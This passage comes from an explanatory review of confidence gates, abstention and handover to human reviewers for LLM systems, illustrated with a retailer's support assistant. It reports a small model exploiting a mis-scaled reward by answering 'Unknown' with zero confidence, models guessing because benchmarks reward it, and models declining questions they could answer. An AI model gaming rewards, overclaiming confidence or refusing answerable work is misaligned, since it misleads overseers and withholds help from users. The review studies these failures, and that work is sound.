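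The study's guarantee doesn't strictly cover its experiments, because the proof requires a correction for the number of thresholds, but the published algorithm checks every observed score at the uncorrected δ and keeps the loosest that passes. The labels also look too generous. An answer counted as right if it was similar enough to the reference, and by that standard even a 3-billion-parameter model got 84% of TriviaQA right, far more than Nguyen's larger models did. The real error rates may therefore be above the stated limits.

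### Learning a better ranking

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tried to improve the score that Jung and colleagues had used. They trained a small neural network on pairs of cases, one where the grader had agreed with people and one where it had not, to score the first higher by a clear margin. The network's input is the grader's probability under many selections of example preferences. Using every possible selection from each of five sets of five examples requires 155 runs of the grader per case.

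They aimed for 85% agreement with people and set δ at 0.1, so at least 90% of the 1,000 splits should have met the target. The table compares the two scores in a chain of three open-weight graders.

| Dataset | Simulated annotators: coverage | Simulated annotators: splits that met the target | Learned ranking: coverage | Learned ranking: splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
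| Chatbot Arena (chat) | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned ranking did better on every dataset, but on two of the four it met the target in well under 90% of splits. With a second chain of graders, it met the target in 42.8% to 82.1% of splits.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to scores that don't rise steadily with agreement, but that explanation is incomplete. If a team fixes the order of thresholds in advance and stops at the first one that fails, a bad ranking should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. The calibration and test cases also came from the same data, so a change in the questions can't explain the failure. Searching for three thresholds at once may have broken the theory's conditions. Whatever the cause, a method described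 as having a guarantee still needs to be checked for how often that guarantee holds.

Scores become less reliable when a grader chooses among many candidates. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement with people than a looser one. When a 72-billion-parameter model graded summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. Their method draws up a shortlist that probably contains the best candidate, then either picks from it or abstains. The error limits of the two stages combine, so a 5% limit at each stage gives an overall guarantee of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

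### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A gate can also gather more evidence before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a grader first judges an answer from its own knowledge. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again. A second threshold applies to the new verdict, and the grader abstains if its confidence is still too low.

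With an error limit of 20% and Qwen3-8B as the grader, the option to search raised coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. At a 5% limit, the same system covered 12% of cases on TriviaQA and almost none on the other three datasets.

The wording of the second prompt seems to have caused most of the gain in coverage that Badshah and colleagues credit to the retrieved evidence. In a control test, they used the same prompt but left the space for search results empty. Coverage on HotpotQA still reached 57%, so about three quarters of the gain came without any evidence. A second pass with no mention of search results reached only 7%.

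The coverage figures also depend on skipping the correction for testing many threshold pairs. The program tried every pair of observed scores as thresholds, up to a million pairs with 1,000 calibration cases. With the full Bonferroni correction, coverage at the 20% error limit fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is far too strict here because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases, and the uncorrected thresholds kept average error within the limit. But a team that wants the formal guarantee would do better to test a short list of pairs fixed in advance.

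The 20% limit applies to all the grader's verdicts, including correct rejections of wrong answers. A support assistant's gate needs a limit on errors among the approvals alone. Suppose the grader reaches 100 verdicts, 20 of them mistaken, and approves 40 answers. If all 20 mistakes are approvals, half of the released answers are wrong, even though the grader meets the 20% limit.

### When the new cases differ from the old ones

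These guarantees all assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set, though some differences do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from one group of models and tested on texts from others, and they still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, when many of the top results had changed, and the error rate stayed within the limit.

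Neither test changed the kind of question. Such a change is the more serious risk, as Alves and Vermeersch found when their probe let through more errors on new datasets. A new model, prompt or product range requires a new calibration set.

Even without any change, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all released answers. Suppose the retailer's assistant releases 900 answers about deliveries, 18 of them wrong, and 100 about outside sellers, 32 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but 32% of the answers about outside sellers are wrong.

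The direct solution is to test each topic separately, which requires enough labels for each. With ten topics and an overall δ of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum sample for a 5% error limit to 104 released answers per topic, all of them correct.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a less demanding way to address the same problem. It requires scores to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of possibly overlapping groups, such as "questions about outside sellers" and "questions about refunds". A typical algorithm finds the combination of group and score where the score differs most from the observed accuracy, giving more weight to combinations that contain more questions. It replaces the scores there with the observed accuracy and repeats until the errors are small in every group. Like other group-by-group corrections, multicalibration can improve a gate's coverage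 as well as its calibration.

The result depends on which groups someone thinks to include. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected the scores of Qwen3-8B's answers by topic, then looked at the computer security answers that scored between 70% and 80%. These answers seemed well calibrated, with an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise, even though the average score was about 76% in both groups.

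Grouping by both topic and features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim, cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks compared with grouping by topic alone. Grouping by the reasoning features alone, without topic labels, also improved calibration within topics.

Multicalibration doesn't by itself guarantee an error rate among released answers. A team still has to test its threshold on fresh data, and small groups remain a problem because a few labelled answers aren't enough to estimate a group's accuracy reliably.

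### What happens when the score is weak

A valid guarantee can still be useless, because if a score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, the procedure meets the error limit by releasing almost nothing. Badshah and colleagues' grader had this problem at strict limits. With a 10% limit, it reached a verdict on 4% of HotpotQA cases when the score was the entropy of its true-or-false verdict. A version trained to predict its own mistakes reached 44% under the same limit. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the trained version raised coverage at a 5% limit from 0% to 71%, but on TriviaQA it lowered coverage from 12% to 0%.

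Stricter statistical methods can't recover that lost coverage, and more calibration data helps only up to a point. When Badshah and colleagues raised the calibration set from 200 to 1,500 cases, coverage on HotpotQA rose from 25% to 53% at a 15% limit but stayed at zero at a 5% limit. When more data stops helping, the operator needs a better score, a more accurate model or a looser limit.

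## Can the model be left to decide for itself when to abstain?

An outside gate needs a scoring step, a threshold and labelled answers to set that threshold. The retailer could skip these by adding a sentence to the assistant's prompt, such as "If you are less than 90% sure, say you don't know", or by using a model trained to abstain when unsure. The assistant could also ask the customer whether the kettle came from an outside seller, which a gate can't do.

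The retailer then relies on the model's confidence being a good indicator of whether its answer is right, and on the model abstaining when that confidence falls below the threshold in the prompt.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four phases with 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. In phase one, four models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, corrected it with temperature scaling, and separately asked the model how confident it was. In phase two, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all had one.

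Confidence in phase one predicted abstention in phase two. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty. Nobody had chosen the confidence level at which each model was as likely to abstain as to answer, which was 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and 38% for Gemma 3 27B. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

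In phase three, the researchers changed the signal inside Gemma. They took the average difference between its activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions cut abstention from about 28% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This is good evidence that an internal signal drives abstention, but the signal may not be pure confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the best option's probability and the probability of abstaining, so the difference could include a general tendency to abstain.

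Abstaining in phase two removed many errors but also many right answers. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, while its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares of right, wrong and declined questions. The last column is approximate because some answers changed between phases.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Questions declined | Right among answers given | Declined questions it got right when forced |
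|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, but the accuracy of its answers rose by only about five percentage points. An outside gate using its phase-one probabilities should do better. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for those probabilities. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the gate released the same share of answers as GPT-4o did, about 94% of the released answers would be correct. The 0.90 may be too high, since the paper gives both 0.81 and 0.62 for Gemma, but even with an AUROC of 0.62, about 73% would be correct.

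Stated confidence may explain part of the gap. It predicted abstention independently of the option probabilities in all four models, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prompt also told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

### Telling the model which threshold to use

In phase four, the prompt told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Abstention rose with T, and the researchers fitted a curve to it:

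$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-T_{50})/\tau}}.$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the instructed threshold at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer, and $\tau$ measures how gradually the model switches between answering and abstaining as the threshold changes. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a $T_{50}$ equal to its confidence and a $\tau$ close to 0.

| Model | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence | $\tau$ | Rise in T that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
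|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 31 | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 17 | 46 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 39 | 109 points |

DeepSeek's $T_{50}$ is nearly right, but its abstention rate rises so gradually that raising the instructed threshold from 0% to 100% would not take abstention from 20% to 80%. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve implies that an instructed threshold of 80% works like a real threshold of about 99%. Even at an instructed threshold of 0%, when it should answer everything, GPT-4o would abstain half the time when its confidence was 54%. Raising T by 10 points improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about 1.1 points.

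Gemma needed a different prompt. With the wording that worked for the other three models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers chose the one with which it abstained on every question. A developer who rewords a prompt, or moves it to another model, could therefore disable the threshold without changing its value.

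These models are now old, and most of them had to answer in a single token, without reasoning. Newer models that reason before answering may follow a stated threshold more closely.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' tests encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which works against any method that makes a model abstain more.

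A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. It also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 20.6% of the questions right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest.

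Their remedy starts with an old idea, which is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0, answering earns

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. When the prompt said that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

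The incentive argument is plausible and the arithmetic is sound, but the work includes no experiment in which a model is trained under the new scoring to see whether it guesses less.

### Frontier models with a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with stated confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But at 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, which means that the share of right answers among those given was below the threshold.

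The researchers also tried a simple outside check that put each question to the model twice, had the same model compare the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows average scores with a penalty of 1 point.

| Model | Neither | Penalty stated in prompt | Outside check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
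| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The outside check did better than the instruction for two models and about as well for the other two, and using both was best for all four. But the check takes three calls instead of one. When no penalty was stated, it also lowered every model's plain accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), and this drop is the disincentive the researchers describe.

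### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can improve the signal itself. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared rewards for a model that gives an answer and a confidence c. The reward is f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong, so an answer with a chance p of being right earns on average

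$$p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c).$$

A reward of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one doesn't depend on the stated confidence c, and it produced the most overconfident models. The negative Brier score, with f(c) = −(1 − c)² for right answers and g(c) = −c² for wrong ones, gives the highest average reward when c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That average is then −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 both when p is 1 and when p is 0. A model can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

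Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The best average reward becomes p − p(1 − p), or p², which always rises with p. Doubling the Brier penalty brings the problem back, because p − 2p(1 − p) is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. The model then gets a higher average reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues saw this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows its accuracy on questions that need facts from several sources, some of which the researchers had removed.

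| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the rewards could be exploited in this way, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is a form of abstention, but its threshold was an unintended result of the penalty's size. The double penalty did almost no harm on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on a harder one. The study used only small models, so it doesn't show how often this happens in larger ones.

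The reward with the single Brier penalty is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' rule. Suppose the training program draws a threshold t at random, counts the answer only if c exceeds t, and charges t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If it draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), the average reward is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2\quad\text{if right},\qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2\quad\text{if wrong}.$$

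These are the rewards in the second row of the table. Training on them prepares the model for every threshold, so the operator can choose one afterwards.

### Training for handover to a person

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models for a system that answers some cases and passes the rest to people. Such a system needs to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence, so the training rewarded this ranking and ignored calibration.

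Their method collects 1,536 sampled answers, 32 for each of 48 questions, and sorts them by stated confidence. It rewards a right answer by a weight that depends on its rank, and penalizes a wrong answer at that rank by the same amount. If a fraction β of the answers rank lower, the weight is roughly −ln(1 − β), which is 0.69 in the middle of the list and 4.6 at the start of the top 1%. The method therefore penalizes a mistake at the start of the top 1% nearly seven times as heavily as one in the middle.

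After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with the ranking method, the most confident tenth of its answers to the multi-source questions used in training were 66.0% right. The figure was 53.5% after training with the Brier penalty and 45.5% after training for correctness alone. The ranking method's ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the Brier method, so better discrimination again came with worse calibration.

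The result was much weaker on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions the model had not trained on. The model got 57% to 59% right overall. To reach 75% accuracy among released answers, the researchers set the threshold at a stated confidence of 100%, the strictest possible setting. The system released 3.0% of the test answers, and 78.9% of those were right. That is about 30 out of 38, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 64% to 89%. The model trained with the Brier penalty released 1.4% of its answers, and 72.2% of those were right, which missed the target.

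In this design the threshold stays outside the model. Training improves the score, and an ordinary gate still uses it.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should also abstain when a question has no answer, and a confidence score may not catch these cases. Kumaran and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark whose subtitle gives its main result as "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". This result fits the incentive argument, because developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward only correct answers.

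*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so marking the answers requires no knowledge of the subject. Models treated these invented concepts much as they treated real but rare ones. The retailer could easily copy the method by inventing products and policies and asking its assistant about them.

Models also differ widely in how often they abstain when they lack the answer. In May 2026, the website Live in the Future listed results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, among those it didn't get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and all three models have newer successors. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the three on a general capability index, so the most capable model doesn't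 necessarily abstain most often.

### Setting, checking and changing the threshold

With an outside gate, the retailer can adjust the threshold by changing one number. If it has kept the scores of past drafts, it can see beforehand how many more answers a looser threshold would let through. A model that abstains by itself returns only "I don't know", with no record of how close it came to answering. To make it slightly less cautious, a developer has to reword the prompt or retrain the model and then measure the effect.

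The retailer can still audit such a model by treating one model version with one prompt as a fixed gate, having staff label a sample of its answers, and putting an upper bound on the error rate as described earlier. It can compare several prompts as it would several thresholds, with the same correction for multiple tests. However, it can't make fine adjustments, and every model update or prompt edit requires a new test.

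Needless refusals are harder to notice than wrong answers, because customers rarely complain about an answer they never saw. A developer can count them by telling the model to answer the questions it declined and having staff mark the results. By this measure, the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study declined many questions they could answer. GPT-5-mini's refusals on SimpleQA, however, were mostly justified. When told to guess, it attempted another 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only about 6 points. Part of the difference is that a blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never when the model has to write a name or date.

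For the retailer, the evidence favours combining the model's own abstention with an outside gate. The model can ask for missing details or say that the policy doesn't cover a case, and the gate checks the model's answers. The team should choose the gate's threshold with the abstention instruction already in the prompt, because that instruction changes which answers reach the gate.

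## What happens to the cases handed to a person?

Customers receive both the answers the gate releases and the replies that staff write to the cases it defers. The accuracy of the whole system is therefore

$$\text{system accuracy}=\kappa\,a+(1-\kappa)\,h,$$

where κ is the coverage, a is the accuracy of the released answers, and h is the share of deferred cases that people get right.

In the first example above, the gate released 600 of 1,000 drafts and 95% of those were right. If staff also get 95% of the other 400 cases right, the whole system is 95% accurate. If they get 75% right, it is 87% accurate. If they get only 57.5% right, which was the accuracy of the blocked drafts, the system is 80% accurate, no better than releasing every draft.

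Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a value for h, the accuracy of reviewers, in their tests on clinical audit cases, so they repeated the analysis with several values. They tested 16 systems against 31 reliability targets. Lowering h from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. No policy that released any verdicts got above 77.5% reliability, and in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, people had to review every case.

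### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's score doesn't account for how good the person is at each kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as a remedy. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is often wrong about a type without pigment. An ordinary gate would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the model should decide, however low its confidence. Learning to defer bases the penalty for handing over a case on the mistakes the person is likely to make on it. A plain reject option applies the same penalty to every rejection, so the two methods are equivalent only if the person is equally good at every kind of case.

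Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when only accuracy matters. For a case x, the system should defer if

$$P(\text{person is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ P(\text{model's best answer is right}\mid x).$$

With costs included, this becomes the threshold rule from earlier, $p>1-D/C-e$, with a separate staff error rate e for each kind of case. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 100 and a handover costs 5. If staff know little about vinegar and steel and get 40% of such questions wrong, the threshold for those questions is 0.55. If they can look up an outside seller's terms and get only 2% wrong, the threshold is 0.93. The system should send a draft that scores 0.70 in the first case and hand the question to staff in the second.

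Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train the model first and compare its confidence with the person's afterwards. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model is trained alone, it fits neither group. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Their method adds "defer" as one more output of the model and rewards that output on examples the expert gets right.

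A retailer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still learn the deferral rule. To do so, it needs a record of which cases its staff get right, which requires a second person to mark their replies. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts, such as a returns team and a product team, but leaves experiments in real-world settings with overlapping expertise to future work.

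### Do people decide as usual after a handover?

These methods treat the person's accuracy on a case as fixed. Simulations of human–AI teams usually do the same. They reuse decisions that people made alone, as if those people would decide the same way after a handover. Two experiments found that the handover changes what people do.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images without knowing that a model had deferred on all of them. Some images came with a message that the model had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the deferral message and 58.4% when they saw neither. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder once they knew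 an image was difficult.

Both figures are far below the 96% accuracy of the individual volunteers who had labelled images from the same project. Those volunteers were different people from the participants here, and the researchers had chosen the 80 images so that the model was wrong on half. Even so, the gap is a reason not to use staff's usual accuracy as h in the formula.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw a model's prediction for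 every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be wrong. The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was likely to be wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
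| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions kept false alarms from leading clinicians to give unneeded treatments, but the clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise, though it would probably have increased unneeded treatments too.

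The gate in this study was nearly perfect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real gate blocks many more right answers (in Alves and Vermeersch's test, 57% of the blocked answers were right), so the people handling the cases would also lose some useful help.

### Should the person see the model's answer?

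In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with seeing nothing from the model, seeing only its prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. People and the model tended to fail on the same images. Most people already agreed with the model where it was right, so its prediction could not help much there, but more people were undecided or disagreed where it was wrong, and its prediction could mislead them.

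Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found almost no effect either way. In their main test, 2,000 people each judged whether 40 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI's estimate was GPT-4o's normalised label score for "True", corrected with labelled examples. The researchers worked out which statements to automate from an earlier round with 1,501 other people, which had shown where participants did better than the model.

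| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see a simplified, three-level estimate | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |

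In the best arrangement, people decided only the statements that GPT-4o gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true. Automating the rest helped because participants relied too much on their own judgment and often overruled a confident estimate that was right. People were still useful on the uncertain statements, and in the first round they were right 62% of the time when GPT-4o's estimate was 50%.

The gate improved accuracy by only 1.6 points over the AI alone, but it saved people time. In the best arrangement, they spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones, compared with 45 seconds when they decided every statement with the same estimates.

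Several differences could explain why showing the AI's answer did harm in two studies and almost none in the third. Jabbour and colleagues measured its effect where about nine in ten predictions were wrong, and Bondi and colleagues where half were. Agarwal and colleagues used the natural mix of uncertain cases, in which the answer GPT-4o rated more likely was right more than half the time. Their participants also saw a calibrated probability, and a figure such as 55% shows that the model is unsure, while the camera-trap participants saw only "animal" or "no animal". The fact-checkers could also search the web, which GPT-4o could not, whereas the people judging photographs had only the same image as the model.

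The deferral message also helped in the photograph study and did harm in the clinical one. Each photograph raised a single question, so people could only take the message as a sign to look harder. The clinicians had three questions to answer about each patient and could still see some of the model's predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or that the visible predictions came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such tools, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had, although the study was too small to test this difference.

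A support system could create the same problem. If a customer asks three questions and the gate releases two of the drafted answers, the staff member who takes over may pay too little attention to the third. None of the three experiments involved free-text replies, where seeing a blocked draft may also save staff some typing. The retailer could test this by hiding the draft from staff in a random half of deferred cases and comparing the accuracy and speed of replies with and without it.

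### Handover in live customer chats

The best field evidence comes from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. In one group, a language-model agent handled some standard chats while a worker supervised and could take over. Workers in the other group handled every chat themselves.

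People took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it started. The researchers compared each of these chats with a similar one that a worker had handled alone. They give changes in duration on a log scale, which the table converts to percentages. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
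|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | up 6 points | down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | down 3 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |

When workers took over a chat with a frustrated customer, they sent fewer messages and made less effort to diagnose the problem or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less when a chat already seems lost, and recommend stepping in earlier. That is plausible, but these comparisons are weaker than the randomised ones. Although the matched chats were similar in issue, customer and worker, a customer who gets angry with the agent might also have been harder for a person to satisfy. Pay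 may matter too, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats outside the agent's scope, while the description of their pay for chats within it mentions only volume.

The randomised comparison covers all the chats the agent was allowed to take. Those chats became about 15% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points, with no clear change in repeat contacts. Ratings rose by 0.09 points on the chats workers still handled alone, probably because workers switched away from them less often.

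Taobao's system did not use a confidence gate, and language models have improved greatly since 2024. Its handovers for requests beyond the agent's abilities are the closest comparison to one, because a gate also acts before the customer has received a bad answer. In those chats, people kept ratings and repeat contacts at their usual level, but customers spent more time.

### When cases have to wait

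Reviewers can also fall behind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the resulting delay in the penalty for a handover, so the best threshold falls as the queue grows.

Suppose staff finish one case every two minutes on average, each minute of waiting costs 0.5, and a wrong answer costs 100 and a handover costs 5, as before. With nobody waiting, a new case takes two minutes, the delay costs 1, and the threshold is 1 − 6/100, or 0.94. With 20 cases waiting, a new one takes 42 minutes, the delay costs 21, and the threshold falls to 0.74. This calculation ignores the extra delay for customers who arrive later, which would lower the threshold further.

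A threshold that moves like this conflicts with a guaranteed error rate. If the retailer tested its gate at 0.94, the guarantee does not cover the answers it releases at 0.74 on a busy afternoon. To keep the guarantee, the retailer has to let the queue grow, add staff or abstain.

Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that a running gate gets feedback only on the drafts people review. If early luck makes answers with a certain score look reliable, the gate may release all of them, leaving no reviews to correct the estimate. Their method therefore uses a cautiously low estimate of accuracy at each score level, which sends more cases to reviewers while evidence is scarce. They tested it in simulations with Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions. The simulations assumed that reviewers are always right, which the experiments with people show is too optimistic.

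### What fills the review queue

The review queue has an unusual mix of hard cases and right answers that happened to score low. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked a model's decisions about details of clinical-trial plans. They confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and all of another 24 chosen at random. The low-confidence decisions were weaker, but the experts still left seven in eight of them unchanged.

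A better confidence score helps reviewers catch more errors in the same amount of time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied financial question answering in which people could review only some of the answers. When they could review 20%, a probe caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than P(True) for one model and 12 points more for another. For a third model, whose output already gave useful signals, the probe did no better than a combination of those signals.

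Past reviews can also guide new ones. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that works out which course of treatment a cancer patient has reached. It bases its confidence on how often physicians' decisions in similar cases agreed. In a simulation, bringing remaining errors down to 5% took 28% less review with this method than with the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than with random review.

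*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) used a grader to pick out legal answers that experts would not need to examine closely, and estimated that this could save up to 50% of expert time on a company's own data and up to 30% on a public benchmark. Managers can't base staffing plans directly on such figures, because deferred cases may take longer than average. Bondi and colleagues, for instance, allowed five to ten seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one.

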